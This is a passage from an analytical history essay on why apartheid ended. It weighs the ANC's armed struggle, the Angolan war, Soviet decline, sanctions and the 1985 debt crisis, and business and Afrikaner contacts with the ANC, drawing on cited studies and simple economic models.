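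The attacks had a clearer effect on which organisation people supported. Lodge concluded, citing a newspaper's opinion survey, that by 1981 the ANC probably had more support in the townships than any other group. He partly credits the press, which had campaigned for Mandela's release. But even Barrell, a severe critic of MK's methods, accepts that fighting gave the ANC a prestige its rivals could not match, and that the funerals and trials of guerrillas added to it. The press published Barrell's findings in August 1996, the week the ANC defended its record before the Truth Commission. *The high cost of moderate success* (Koch, 1996) contrasted his account with the ANC's.

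Ronnie Kasrils, a former head of MK intelligence, gives the armed struggle more credit. In Politicsweb's *How the armed struggle succeeded*, he argues that South Africa's lack of forests and friendly borders did not deter MK because the people gave it cover. The number of MK fighters captured suggests that this cover was limited. MK helped make the ANC the organisation the government would have to negotiate with, but it did much less to bring the government to negotiate.

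### The war on the neighbours

Guerrilla movements in southern Africa relied on neighbouring states for headquarters and training (van der Hoog and Kegel, 2026, *Frontline state security*). South Africa tried to deter these states from hosting them. Its raids killed 12 people at Matola, in Mozambique, in 1981 and 42 in Maseru, the capital of Lesotho, in 1982, according to South African History Online's *Cross border raids*. South Africa also armed Renamo, a rebel movement that was wrecking rural Mozambique.

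In March 1984 Mozambique's president, Samora Machel, signed the Nkomati Accord with South Africa, in which each country promised not to shelter the other's enemies. Mozambique expelled nearly all ANC members, while South Africa secretly went on helping Renamo. According to Barrell's *Leading from behind*, MK lost the main base from which it ran operations inside South Africa, infiltration almost stopped, and the fighters it had hurried across the border suffered very heavy losses.

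South African officials called the accord a "body blow" to the ANC and predicted fewer attacks, according to *Review armed struggle* (1985), but attacks tripled. The township revolt gave guerrillas recruits and places to hide, and the ANC briefly trained some local activists to use grenades. In 1985 MK lost unusually few people per attack, but its losses per attack rose again in 1986 as the police recovered control.

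### Angola and Cuito Cuanavale

The fighting that cost South Africa most was outside its borders. It had governed Namibia, a former German colony, since the First World War. Jansen van Rensburg's *Standoff attacks by PLAN* notes that the United Nations ended South Africa's mandate in 1966, but South Africa rejected the decision. The Namibian independence movement, SWAPO, fought from bases in Angola, whose Marxist government relied on Cuban troops and Soviet arms. South Africa raided Angola and supported UNITA, an Angolan rebel army that also received American aid. The ANC's largest camps were in Angola too. In 1984 guerrillas there mutinied, partly because their commanders were sending them to fight UNITA instead of sending them home, and the ANC executed seven of them.

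In August 1987 the Angolan army, with Soviet advisers, advanced on UNITA's territory in the south-east. About 3,000 South African troops helped UNITA stop the advance at the Lomba River, where they destroyed an Angolan brigade in October. The Angolans fell back to the town of Cuito Cuanavale, and Cuba sent reinforcements. South African and UNITA forces attacked the defences east of the town several times, and their last assault failed in the minefields on 23 March 1988.

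Both sides claimed victory. South African officers said they had saved UNITA and had never planned to take the town. Their official count was 31 South Africans and more than 4,500 Angolans and Cubans killed. Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, said his troops had broken the South African army's advance. Mandela, visiting Cuba in 1991, called the battle a turning point in the struggle against apartheid.

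The two claims concern different stages of the fighting. South Africa won on the Lomba but later failed at Cuito Cuanavale. Meanwhile, more than 10,000 Cuban soldiers moved south towards the Namibian border. They had new airfields and modern fighters that South Africa, under a UN arms embargo since 1977, could not match. In June 1988 Cuban aircraft bombed the Calueque dam, and 12 South African soldiers died in that day's fighting. South Africa could have fought on, but only with many more troops and many more white deaths.

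The war was already expensive. By most estimates, defence spending rose from about 2 per cent of national income in the early 1970s to about 4 per cent in the late 1980s, while the economy was hardly growing.

### White conscripts

White rule depended on Black labour, but also on white men for its army. After 1977 every white man had to serve for two years, followed by up to 720 days of shorter camps. From late 1984 many conscripts served in the townships rather than on the border, and the End Conscription Campaign, formed in 1983, grew quickly. Some of its leaders had secret links with the ANC, according to Barrell.

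The number of men who avoided service is uncertain. The defence minister told parliament that 7,589 had failed to report in January 1985, compared with 1,596 in the whole of 1984. The Defence Force disputed the claim that draft-dodging had increased sharply, and some of the missing men were probably students entitled to a deferment. Men who openly refused to serve could be imprisoned for six years. In August 1988, 143 men publicly declared that they would not serve, and the government banned the campaign's activities that month. In September 1989, 771 men made the same declaration.

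These numbers were too small to limit the army, which called up tens of thousands of men a year. Resistance to conscription probably mattered more as a warning of how heavy casualties would affect white opinion. South African commanders had reason to be careful with conscripts' lives, and Black Angolan and Namibian units did much of the fighting for South Africa. In December 1989, with the Namibian war over, De Klerk cut the initial period of service to one year.

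### The New York Accords

Angola, Cuba and South Africa began talks in London in May 1988, with the United States as mediator. The Soviet Union encouraged its allies to settle. On 22 December the three governments signed the New York Accords. South Africa agreed to leave Namibia and allow elections under a 1978 UN plan, and Cuba agreed to withdraw its 50,000 troops from Angola by July 1991. SWAPO won 57 per cent of the vote in November 1989, and Namibia became independent in March 1990.

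The settlement is the best evidence for Cuba's version of the battle, because South Africa had delayed the UN plan for ten years and then accepted it within months of the Cuban advance. But South Africa also got the Cuban withdrawal that it and the United States had demanded since the early 1980s.

The ANC had no part in the negotiations and lost its bases in Angola. The signatories promised not to let anyone use their territory for violence against other states in the region, and in 1989 the ANC moved its fighters to Tanzania and Uganda, even further from South Africa. Attacks inside South Africa fell by more than a quarter that year. The loss of the camps may explain part of the fall, but there had been unusually many attacks in 1988 because of resistance to the municipal elections that October.

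### Soviet policy

The Soviet Union and its allies had supplied most of MK's weapons and training. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, wanted to spend less on distant wars and improve relations with the United States. Some Soviet scholars and officials began to say publicly that South Africa needed a political settlement. Vladimir Shubin, who handled relations with the ANC for the Soviet Communist Party, has denied that Moscow pressed the ANC to give up the armed struggle, and Soviet training for MK continued after 1988. By 1990, though, communist rule had collapsed in Eastern Europe, and the ANC could no longer count on its suppliers.

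This weakened the ANC's military option when some of its leaders already doubted it. The *Introduction* to Barrell's thesis dates the first serious interest in negotiation to 1986, after the township revolt had failed to bring down the government. Others were still preparing for insurrection. In 1988 Operation Vula began smuggling senior leaders into the country to build an underground command. Its organisers hid it from much of the ANC's leadership, and the police uncovered it in 1990. The ANC suspended the armed struggle in August that year.

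The change also weakened the government's position abroad. South Africa had presented itself to Western governments as a barrier to Soviet expansion, and some had treated apartheid as the lesser evil. Barrell argues that by 1990 the government needed much deeper reforms to keep Western powers from tightening sanctions.

### De Klerk's account

In the speech of 2 February 1990 that legalised the ANC and the Communist Party, F. W. de Klerk told parliament that events in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had weakened organisations that depended on support from there. He wrote in his autobiography, *The Last Trek* (1998), that Soviet influence in southern Africa and over the ANC had been one of the government's main strategic worries for decades, and that its near disappearance within a few months made a bolder approach possible. He also drew encouragement from Namibia, where an election had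 brought a former guerrilla movement to power peacefully. The economist Philip Levy, who doubts that sanctions had much effect, also counts the Soviet collapse among the main causes of change.

Officials had held secret talks with Mandela in prison for several years before the Berlin Wall fell, and P. W. Botha, De Klerk's predecessor, met him in July 1989. The fall of communism therefore cannot explain why the government started talking to the ANC. It could explain why De Klerk went further than Botha, who had neither released Mandela nor lifted the ban on the ANC. The timing fits, since De Klerk's cabinet discussed its plans in December 1989, a month after the Wall fell. De Klerk also had a reason to stress communism's defeat, because it let him tell white voters that he was acting from strength.

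The ANC's military weakness could equally have led the government to concede nothing. By 1990 MK had lost its bases and much of its foreign support, and Barrell judges that the state had clearly established military superiority over it. If Soviet backing for the ANC had been the only obstacle to reform, the government could have repealed some racial laws and kept the vote for whites only. Instead it negotiated with the ANC, at a time when unemployment was about 30 per cent, capital was leaving the country and the townships remained hostile.

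## How much damage did sanctions and the debt crisis do?

Foreign governments refused to sell South Africa arms and oil, and later refused to buy some of its exports. Foreign companies sold their South African businesses, and foreign banks stopped lending to the country. The banks did the most damage, and they acted more than a year before the United States Congress passed its main sanctions law.

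### Arms and oil

In November 1973 the Arab oil producers stopped selling to South Africa, but Iran kept supplying it (Evenett 2002, *The Impact of Economic Sanctions on South African Exports*). Later embargoes were no tighter. According to *Economic Sanctions* (1992), a review of 27 sanctions cases worldwide by the US Congress's General Accounting Office, South Africa still got all the oil it needed through independent traders.

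The embargoes did cost money. South Africa built its own arms industry and made petrol from coal, and GAO judged both industries expensive and inefficient because the same capital would have earned more elsewhere. But the government had been bearing this expense since the 1970s without changing its policies.

### Trade sanctions

The United States banned imports of krugerrands, South African gold coins, in October 1985. In 1986 Denmark banned almost all trade with South Africa, while the European Community, Japan and six Commonwealth countries banned selected goods such as iron and steel. That October the US Senate overrode President Reagan's veto of the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act. The act banned imports of South African coal, iron, steel, uranium, textiles and farm products, and stopped Americans from making new loans or investments there. It did not cover gold bullion, South Africa's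 largest export.

Producers in the sanctioning countries had an interest in which goods were banned. Coal, steel and textiles were plentiful on world markets, and GAO notes that rich countries boycotted such goods more readily because doing so also reduced competition for their own producers. The act also had loopholes. *Effects of Financial Autarky and Integration*, Coulibaly's paper for the Federal Reserve, mentions that Americans could still import lobster tails caught in South African waters if the ship that processed them was not South African.

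GAO estimated that South Africa lost $266 million in exports to Western boycotts in 1987 and recovered all but $44 million of this in 1988 by selling elsewhere. Its earlier estimates were higher. In June 1988, GAO's *U.S. Sanctions Against South Africa* put total trade losses at $624 million, and that September GAO's *South Africa* put the losses from American sanctions alone at $417 million. These figures evidently measure different things, but even the largest was only about 3 per cent of annual exports of roughly $20 billion. Exporters also had to sell coal at a discount to find new customers.

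Evenett studied a narrower matter, which was how much less the sanctioning countries themselves bought. He used a gravity equation, which predicts trade between two countries from their incomes and the distance between them. In simplified form:

imports = (1 − s) × (importer's income × exporter's income ÷ world income) × a factor for distance and prices

Here s is the share of trade that sanctions block. For each year from 1978 to 1999, Evenett compared eight industrial countries' imports from South Africa with their imports from 30 other middle-income countries. He dropped the tenth of country pairs that traded most relative to their incomes and the tenth that traded least, because they distorted the results. The table shows how far imports from South Africa were below the predicted level in a typical year.

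| Importer | 1978–85 | 1986–91 (sanctions) | 1992–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 33% | 44% |
| Britain, France and Italy | 39% | 27% | 22% |

Evenett concludes that sanctions cut American imports from South Africa by a third. But Americans were already buying 22 per cent less than predicted before 1986, although the gap was not statistically significant in any single year. Measured from that lower level, imports fell by about 15 per cent, from 78 to 67 per cent of the predicted amount. Oddly, European imports moved closer to the predicted level after sanctions began, and he found no clear effect for Denmark, Norway and Sweden, even though all three had banned nearly all trade. The method is probably too rough to measure the effect of sanctions precisely. It also leaves out whatever South Africa sold to other countries instead, so its overall loss could have been small even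 if American purchases fell sizeably.

### The debt crisis of 1985

Shares and other ownership stakes fell from 60 per cent of what South Africa owed to foreigners in 1970 to 27 per cent in 1984, and loans made up the rest. The loans were also falling due sooner. Hirsch (1989), in *The Origins and Implications of South Africa's Continuing Financial Crisis*, shows that debt repayable within a year rose from 49 per cent of foreign debt in 1980 to 72 per cent in 1985.

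Lenders preferred short loans after Mexico defaulted in 1982. American banks could also hide their business with South Africa by lending to its banks, because nobody published such loans. South African banks were eager to borrow abroad because interest rates at home were much higher, reaching 25 per cent in August 1984. They often borrowed for a few months and lent the money at home for years. The Reserve Bank, the country's central bank, encouraged foreign borrowing and kept poor records of when the loans fell due.

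This was profitable only while the rand held its value. A South African bank that borrowed $1 million in 1983 at 10 per cent would have received about 1.2 million rand, at the exchange rate implied by the Reserve Bank's debt figures. Lending this at 20 per cent would have given it about 1.46 million rand a year later, but repaying the $1.1 million it then owed would have cost about 2.2 million rand at the 1984 rate. The rand fell partly because the price of gold fell, from a peak of $850 an ounce in early 1980 to about $300 in early 1985. Between 1980 and 1985 South Africa's foreign debt rose by 39 per cent in dollars but almost fivefold in rand.

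The crisis itself took six weeks:

- 20 July 1985: after ten months of township revolt, the government declares a state of emergency. Within a week shares in Johannesburg lose 11 billion rand in value, and France restricts new investment.
- 31 July: Chase Manhattan, a large American bank, announces that it will not renew loans to South African borrowers as they fall due. Other American banks follow, then British ones.
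- 15 August: President P. W. Botha speaks to a National Party congress in Durban. Foreign governments expect major reforms, but he offers Black people no concessions and attacks foreign pressure. People call it the "Rubicon" speech, because he says that the country is crossing the Rubicon.
- 16 August: the rand falls by 20 per cent.
- 27 August: the rand reaches a record low of $0.35, and the government closes the stock exchange and the currency market. The governor of the Reserve Bank, Gerhard de Kock, flies to London, New York and Washington for help but does not get it.
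- 2 September: the government suspends repayment of most short-term debt until the end of the year.

Chase could withdraw its money by waiting for its loans to fall due, without suing or declaring a default. Other banks then had a reason to get their own money out before the dollars ran out. German and Swiss banks had lent for longer periods, but they would not replace the money the Americans were withdrawing.

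The debt standstill covered about $10 billion at first and eventually about $14 billion. The government kept paying interest, and it exempted trade credits, the loans that importers use to pay for goods, to keep trade going. GAO's *South Africa*, a February 1990 briefing, describes the three later agreements with the banks. South Africa was to repay about $500 million by mid-1987, $1.3 billion by mid-1990 and $1.5 billion by the end of 1993, when some $6.5 billion would still be frozen.

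South Africa was short of dollars rather than bankrupt. Some bankers told GAO that it had borrowed too little for an economy of its size. In December 1989 its debt sold for about 70 per cent of face value, compared with 36 per cent for Mexico's and 13 per cent for Argentina's. But hardly any bank would give it a new long-term loan.

### Why repaying debt meant stopping booms

A country that spends more foreign currency than it earns has to borrow the difference or use up its reserves. South Africa made few of its own machines, so its factories imported more whenever they expanded. Until the 1980s, foreign loans and investment paid for the extra imports.

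Suppose exports earn 28 billion rand a year and imports cost 24 billion when the economy is growing slowly. The remaining 4 billion goes to foreign creditors and to investors taking their money out. If growth picks up to 5 per cent and imports rise to 27 billion, only 1 billion is left for those payments. Before 1985 a foreign loan would have covered the other 3 billion. Without one, the Reserve Bank has to use its reserves, and reserves of 5 billion would run out in under two years. The bank therefore raises interest rates until firms and households cut their spending and imports fall back to 24 billion.

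Hirsch describes this happening after the small recovery of 1987. Imports rose, the rand and the gold price fell, and the reserves shrank by 28 per cent in the first seven months of 1988, while the Reserve Bank restricted credit. Coulibaly's trade figures fit the argument. The current account, roughly what a country earns abroad minus what it spends there, went from an average deficit of 2 per cent of national income before 1985 to a surplus of 2.4 per cent between 1985 and 1993. A growing middle-income country would normally run a deficit, because it needs to import machinery.

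Slow growth also undermined the government's attempt to win people over with better township services, which Hirsch estimated would need growth of well over 3 per cent a year. The economy grew by an average of 1.5 per cent a year between 1985 and 1989, more slowly than the population. In 1989 De Kock warned that growth would not exceed 2 per cent if capital kept leaving at the same rate, and that economic reform was useless without political reform.

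### The companies that left

Between 350 and 400 American companies had direct investments in South Africa at the start of 1984. Seven left that year, 39 in 1985 and 40 in 1986, and by mid-1988 only 136 remained, according to figures that Coulibaly collects. Barclays, the largest British investor, also sold its stake in its South African bank in late 1986. Multinational Monitor (1986) reports that the stake was 40 per cent.

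Critics argued that sanctions punished the wrong people. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank that opposed sanctions, complained in *U.S. Sanctions on South Africa* that American firms had sold their plants to South African businessmen at "firesale prices". The factories kept running under white South African owners.

The exchange rules supported part of this objection. In September 1985 the government brought back a separate currency for foreign investors, the "financial rand". Suppose an American firm sold a factory for 10 million rand when a rand was worth $0.40. At the ordinary rate it would have received $4 million. Under the new rules it had to sell its rand to another foreigner who wanted to invest in South Africa, so the Reserve Bank paid out no dollars. The discount was usually about 40 per cent, which would have left the firm with $2.4 million.

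Most of the harm to South Africa came from losing the foreign owners, not from the sales themselves. A South African company that bought an existing factory added no machines to the country, and the factory could no longer rely on a foreign parent for new capital and technology. Evenett thinks the departures may also explain why American imports from South Africa fell even further behind after the United States lifted its sanctions in 1991, because firms that had sold their subsidiaries had found other suppliers. Disinvestment probably made some white businessmen richer at first and the economy poorer later, though nobody has measured the two effects separately.

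Campaigners were not the only reason companies left South Africa. Hirsch notes that companies, including German firms under little pressure at home, were already leaving before the sanctions movement revived in late 1984. The government had relaxed its exchange controls in 1983, which made leaving easier, just as the falling gold price made staying less profitable.

### How much growth did South Africa lose?

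The simplest measure is the money that left South Africa. GAO's fuller report, *South Africa* (June 1990), counts at least $10.8 billion between January 1985 and June 1989. Of this, $3.7 billion repaid foreign banks. The other $7.1 billion was a mixture of other debt repayments and capital flight, in which owners moved their money abroad to keep it safe. The true total was probably higher, because some money left illegally. GAO counted money that left for any reason, so its total is not an estimate of what sanctions cost.

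Coulibaly tried to estimate the lost output. He treats 1985 to 1993 as a period when the world cut South Africa off financially, and compares it with the years before and after. The table shows average annual growth.

| | 1976–84 | 1985–93 | 1994–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 2.2% | 0.8% | 3.7% |
| Investment | 0.2% | −2.6% | 5.0% |

Coulibaly calculates that after 1985 output per worker was on average 9.5 per cent lower than if it had kept growing at 2.2 per cent, and that investment was about 26 per cent lower.

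He then built a growth model to check whether losing access to foreign capital could have had this effect. In the model the country starts with about a third of the capital it will eventually need, and it normally borrows abroad to reach that level faster. During the embargo it cannot borrow, and 2.4 per cent of its output leaves the country every year. Output (y) then has to cover everything:

y = c + 0.024y + i

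Here c is consumption and i is investment, including the cost of installing new machines. In the model, the embargo lowers output by an average of 3.5 per cent over eight years. The result depends heavily on the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. The loss is 1.2 per cent if their share is a third, and 39 per cent if it is an implausibly high 70 per cent.

The model therefore accounts for a little over a third of the 9.5 per cent shortfall. Coulibaly considers and rejects other causes, but he does not test whether the price of gold distorts his comparison, whose first period includes the gold boom. In his data, output per worker rose by about 15 per cent between 1978 and 1981, then by only 0.9 per cent a year from 1981 to 1984, before the banks stopped lending. Investment fell by 2.7 per cent a year from 1981 to 1984. Both rates are almost the same as during the embargo.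 The refusal of credit may have prevented a recovery, but the slowdown had begun earlier.

The effect of unrest is just as hard to separate. Coulibaly argues that the years after 1985 were no more unstable than earlier ones, and cites a country-risk rating that was worse just before the embargo than during it. But political violence killed nearly four times as many people in 1985 and 1986 as the revolt of 1976 had, and a rating that was bad before the banks left suggests that unrest helped to drive them away. Growth recovered after 1994, but sanctions, the standstill and most of the political conflict had all ended within a few years of each other. *Policy change and economic growth*, a South African policy paper, attributes the slow growth to sanctions, instability and poor economic policy together. The evidence does not allow a more exact division.

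He is more convincing when he rules out a world slump, since other middle-income countries grew slightly faster after 1985 than before. But South Africa depended much more on gold than most of them did.

### Was the effect mainly psychological?

Levy (1999) argues in *Sanctions on South Africa* that sanctions probably played a very small part in ending apartheid, because they did limited economic damage and came several years before the political change. He thinks their main effect was psychological, and gives more weight to the collapse of the communist bloc.

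His first point is strong for trade sanctions but weaker for credit. His second is also weaker for credit, because a shortage of capital does more harm the longer it lasts. Each year without new factories lowers output in later years, whereas exporters need only a year or two to find new customers. But South Africa was not about to default when F. W. de Klerk legalised the ANC in February 1990. According to GAO, it had by then renewed roughly half of the approximately $2 billion of debt outside the standstill that had been due that year, and had agreed easier terms for the frozen loans. The longer-term shortage of capital remained, and financial experts in South Africa told GAO that foreign lenders were waiting to see how the political system would change.

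Sanctions can have a political effect even when their impact is psychological. In *The Theory of International Economic Sanctions* (1988), the economists William Kaempfer and Anton Lowenberg argue on theoretical grounds that sanctions change policy in the target country by strengthening some political groups and weakening others, so the amount of economic damage need not predict the result. They also argue that pressure groups in the sanctioning country shape the measures to suit themselves, which fits the American choice to sanction coal, steel and textiles.

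GAO reached a similar conclusion from its 27 cases. Moderate sanctions with a credible threat of worse to come gave businesses a reason to lobby their government, while harsh sanctions could make people rally round the government. GAO thinks white South Africans reacted in both ways, but that the lobbying mattered more. It adds that South Africa did about 80 per cent of its trade with six Western countries, and that many whites thought of themselves as part of the West and disliked being outcasts. This reading is plausible but rests on the judgement of officials and analysts. The effect of fearing future sanctions is also hard to separate from that of the damage already done, since the debt crisis had shown business leaders how quickly foreign money could leave.

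### Why the banks' pressure depended on the townships

For many years, anti-apartheid groups had asked banks to stop lending to South Africa. Chase did so eleven days after the government declared a state of emergency to put down a revolt. Hirsch thinks the banks mainly feared losing their money, but notes that American banks moved first and that American campaigners had become much stronger after the army entered the townships. Both the fear of losses and the pressure from campaigners depended on the revolt, which made South African loans look riskier and more embarrassing to hold.

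Foreign capital had also fled after the Sharpeville shootings in 1960, but the government crushed the protests, American lenders came back, and a decade of fast growth followed. Capital left again after the Soweto revolt of 1976, and the outflow lasted until the gold price soared in 1979. In 1985, by contrast, gold was cheap and the revolt continued.

The government knew that its creditors were watching. It promised several reforms in January 1986 and lifted the first state of emergency just before the first agreement with the banks was complete. It declared a second, harsher emergency only afterwards. That summer its ambassador in London warned that South Africa might stop repaying its debts altogether if Western governments imposed sanctions, though the US Congress passed its sanctions act anyway. Banks had reason to take the warning seriously, because they had few ways to seize the assets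 of a country that refused to pay.

The banks put less pressure on the government once protest weakened. In December 1985 Desmond Tutu and other church leaders asked the banks to postpone any agreement until there was fundamental reform. In early 1986 the chairman of Barclays refused to lend new money or join a formal rescheduling until institutional racial discrimination ended. But by March 1987 the second state of emergency had weakened the revolt and kept the townships off foreign television. The banks then signed an agreement that, on Hirsch's account, made no political demands. A researcher quoted by Multinational Monitor (1988) called this the loss of "a major source of financial pressure". In the first quarter of 1987 more capital entered South Africa than left it, for the first time in ten quarters.

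The improvement was brief, and long-term lending did not return. In October 1989 the government released eight senior political prisoners and announced its third agreement with the banks. *Work in Progress*, a left-wing South African magazine, took the timing as proof of the power of financial sanctions. The timing suggests a link, but a Commonwealth summit was also about to discuss sanctions, and protest had revived at home.

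The government could replace most of its lost export customers within two years, but it could not replace its lenders. In one financial year of the late 1980s it raised 195 million rand in private loans abroad, while about 6.5 billion rand left the country in 1988. Black South Africans had no say over foreign banks, but by making the country hard to govern they had made it a bad risk for the lenders its growth depended on.

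## Why did business leaders and part of the Afrikaner elite turn to the ANC?

For most of the twentieth century, white rule served employers well. The pass laws and the ban on African strikes held wages down, and the police kept order. African miners earned no more in real terms in 1969 than in 1911, according to Elisabeth Wood's comparison of South Africa and El Salvador, *Un camino insurgente a la democracia* (2001). The pass laws also let employers get rid of union activists for good by dismissing them.

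By 1985 African unions were legal, the pass laws were failing, and the costs of unrest kept rising. An official of the Chamber of Mines told Wood that in the worst areas barricades often kept a fifth of the workforce from getting to work, and that others came exhausted after a night of violence. Executives blamed much of the trouble at work on workers' lack of a vote. One pointed out that a government could outlaw an organisation but not the workers. These interviews date from 1997, when business had good reason to present itself to an ANC government as an early supporter of reform.

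### Investment, profits and capital flight

Investment fell from more than a quarter of national income in the early 1980s to about a sixth in the early 1990s. According to Wood, private investment began to decline in the 1970s. It fell further after each wave of protest and recovered only between 1979 and 1981, when the gold price soared.

Suppose a factory costs 100 million rand and would earn 15 million a year indefinitely. At an interest rate of 12 per cent, those earnings are worth 125 million today, so the owner builds it. If he thinks there is a 5 per cent chance each year of losing the factory to revolution or nationalisation, the earnings are worth only about 88 million, so he doesn't build it. He can make this decision without having a view on apartheid or speaking to a politician.

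Wood cites a statistical study by the economist James Heintz, who found that strikes and political detentions explained most of the fall in investment between 1971 and 1992. *Capital Accumulation and Macro Policy in South Africa* reaches the same conclusion and finds that the effect did not depend on how profitable firms were. But Heintz (2000), in *Distribution, investment, and employment in South Africa*, found that profit rates and growth strongly affected investment, as did conflict.

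*Deconstructing profitability under apartheid* (Nattrass, 2014) attributes the long fall in profits since the 1960s mainly to capital becoming less productive. The rate of profit is the owners' share of output multiplied by output per rand of capital. If a firm with 100 million rand of capital produces 50 million a year and its owners keep 40 per cent, they earn 20 per cent on their capital. If output falls to 40 million, they earn 16 per cent, even though the workers' share has not grown. Nattrass thinks much of the investment of the late apartheid years went into the wrong things.

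The decline began when white rule looked secure, so the revolt of the 1980s cannot have started it. The revolt probably made owners who already earned poor returns even less willing to invest. About twenty yearly figures are too few to measure exactly how much each cause contributed, especially as detentions rose sharply just when foreign banks stopped lending.

Owners could also move money abroad. Mohamed and Finnoff's *Capital Flight from South Africa, 1980 to 2000* estimates that capital flight averaged 10.3 per cent of national income a year from 1980 to 1985. The estimate compares the foreign currency that entered the country with its recorded uses, then adjusts for false invoices, such as those of an exporter who sells goods for $100, reports $80 and keeps $20 overseas. Capital flight peaked in 1981–82 and again in 1984, which means much of it came before the township revolt, when foreign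 loans were easy to get.

The estimate of capital flight for 1986 and 1987 is negative. Large sums left the country in those years, but much of this was recorded debt repayment, which the method does not count as flight. With dollars scarce and exchange controls tighter, owners probably had fewer ways to get their money out, which gave them more reason to care who would govern next. Capital flight rose again to 9.2 per cent a year from 1994 to 2000, so business leaders' willingness to talk to the ANC evidently did not mean that they trusted it.

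### Relly's meeting with the ANC

Eleven days after the debt standstill began, Gavin Relly, the chairman of Anglo American, flew to Zambia to meet the ANC. The talks, usually called the Lusaka meeting, took place at President Kenneth Kaunda's private lodge in a game park about 250 miles east of Lusaka. The ANC sent its president, Oliver Tambo, and five others, including Thabo Mbeki, its publicity chief, and Chris Hani, a leader of MK, according to the catalogue entry for the minutes in the University of London's *African National Congress* papers.

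Relly's party of seven represented only a narrow part of South African business. The Los Angeles Times' *South African Businessmen, Guerrillas Meet* (1985) lists three company heads or senior executives, the head of a business lobby and three editors. The paper's earlier report, *Businessmen to Meet Rebels*, named Mike Rosholt of the industrial group Barlow Rand among those expected, but he did not go.

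Anglo wanted to find out what the ANC planned for the economy and to persuade it to change those plans. Michael Spicer, an Anglo director, later said that the ANC had "simply not thought" about economics, according to Financial Mail's *When Anglo met the ANC in Lusaka* (2022), an extract from a book by journalist Pieter du Toit. Tambo told the visitors bluntly that an ANC government would nationalise some major corporations. The ANC wanted white allies with influence over the government, and Mbeki was reportedly disappointed that the meeting brought no quick results. Mbeki thought businessmen had come first because they dealt in facts rather than "poems and dreams".

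After six hours the two sides had agreed only that further talks would be useful. Relly called for Mandela's unconditional release. President Botha called the businessmen disloyal, and Harry Oppenheimer, Relly's predecessor at Anglo, was unhappy about the trip. A report from the time, reprinted in the Mail & Guardian's *Yen Years Ago* (1995), expressed doubt that the two sides had much in common beyond being South African and wanting democracy with as little suffering as possible.

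Others soon followed. Frederik van Zyl Slabbert, the leader of the liberal Progressive Federal Party, met ANC leaders in Lusaka in October. His colleague Peter Gastrow had arranged the meeting through Howard Barrell, later the historian of MK. Barrell's telegram, reproduced by South African History Online, disguised the invitation as interest in a book. The main association of Black business owners met the ANC in May 1986. In London, the journalist Anthony Sampson helped arrange meetings between Tambo and businessmen.

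### Which businesses moved first

English-speaking firms moved before Afrikaner ones, partly because they had less to lose. The National Party had long been suspicious of "English" capital and, according to Ryklief, steered contracts towards Afrikaner companies. Anglo American also had a liberal tradition, and it owned factories and newspapers as well as mines, so unrest anywhere in the economy hurt it.

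- **Manufacturing** had the strongest economic reasons to want reform, because it needed skilled workers, local customers and imported machines. In 1986 its main association, the Federated Chamber of Industries, called for South African citizenship and a secret ballot for everyone, with vaguely worded protection for minorities.
- **Mining** was under less pressure. Moll, in *Mishap or crisis*, shows that its earnings boomed in the 1980s while manufacturing and farming struggled. Anglo's politics were unusual among the mining houses, and even Anglo dismissed tens of thousands of strikers in 1987.
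- **Finance** felt the debt crisis directly. In January 1987 newspapers carried advertisements calling for the legalisation of the ANC, and a judge appointed by Botha found that Chris Ball, the head of Barclays' South African bank, had knowingly lent the money for them. Ball denied it.
- **Farming** moved last. Farmers still relied on low-paid workers with few alternatives, and many in the Transvaal and the Orange Free State turned to parties that opposed reform altogether.

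These divisions mattered less as ownership became more concentrated. Departing foreign firms sold their factories to South African groups, which already had interests in several sectors, and leading executives held shares across the economy. In January 1985 the main business organisations, including the usually conservative Afrikaner ones, jointly called for a common citizenship and an end to the pass laws and forced removals. After Botha's "Rubicon" speech in August, many also asked for Mandela's release and negotiations with the ANC. Afrikaner tycoons preferred private appeals. In early 1986 Anton Rupert, whose Rembrandt group had made its fortune in tobacco, wrote to Botha asking him to renounce apartheid, but Botha refused.

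### Dakar and the talks in England

Slabbert resigned from parliament in 1986 because he thought it had become irrelevant. He and a colleague, Alex Boraine, then founded an institute to promote democracy, and in July 1987 it took about 60 South Africans to Dakar, Senegal, to meet 17 ANC members led by Mbeki. Most of the visitors were Afrikaners, mainly academics, writers, clergymen and professionals. They wanted to know whether the ANC would negotiate and what place Afrikaners would have under majority rule. The ANC wanted to show Afrikaners that it was not fighting them as a people. In a joint statement, the two sides favoured a negotiated settlement and accepted the armed struggle as a historical fact, though not all the visitors could support it. Right-wing protesters met some of the visitors at the airport on their return.

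The visitors to Dakar could not speak for the government, but a smaller, more secret series of talks came closer to it. In 1987 Tambo asked British businessmen for help in reaching influential Afrikaners. Michael Young, an executive at the London mining company Consolidated Gold Fields, took up the request. The company had large South African interests, and its chairman agreed to pay for the talks. Between late 1987 and 1990 Young brought ANC exiles and Afrikaner academics together about a dozen times, mostly at Mells Park, a country house in Somerset.

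Willie Esterhuyse, a philosopher at Stellenbosch University, led the Afrikaner side. The National Intelligence Service, the government's civilian spy agency, asked him to report on the meetings. He agreed but told Mbeki, so the ANC knew the government would hear what was said. Willem de Klerk, F. W. de Klerk's elder brother, joined later. Gold Fields hoped to protect its investments, while the ANC wanted a channel to the government that neither side would have to admit to. The participants discussed Mandela's release, the armed struggle and guarantees for white people, but had no authority to settle these issues.

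### The government's talks with Mandela

Officials had their own contacts with the ANC. According to Wood, some met ANC members secretly in Geneva in 1984, a year before Relly's trip. In early 1985 Botha offered Mandela release if he renounced violence, and Mandela refused. That November Kobie Coetsee, the justice minister, visited him in hospital in Cape Town. Mandela had written to ask for a meeting, without first consulting the ANC.

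From May 1988 a committee of officials, led in practice by Niel Barnard, the head of the National Intelligence Service, met Mandela regularly in prison. It wanted the ANC to give up violence, break with the Communist Party and drop its demand for majority rule. Mandela refused all three. When Tambo smuggled in a message asking what Mandela was discussing, Mandela answered that he wanted "a meeting between the ANC and the government", according to Sowetan's *Secret talks that led apartheid state, Struggle stalwarts to table* (2021).

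In a 1989 memorandum to Botha, Mandela proposed that the two sides address the demand for majority rule in an undivided country and white people's demand for guarantees that majority rule would not mean Black domination. Botha met him for tea in July but made no commitments. In September intelligence officers met Mbeki and Jacob Zuma in Switzerland to find out whether the ANC was ready to negotiate.

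### How Afrikaners split

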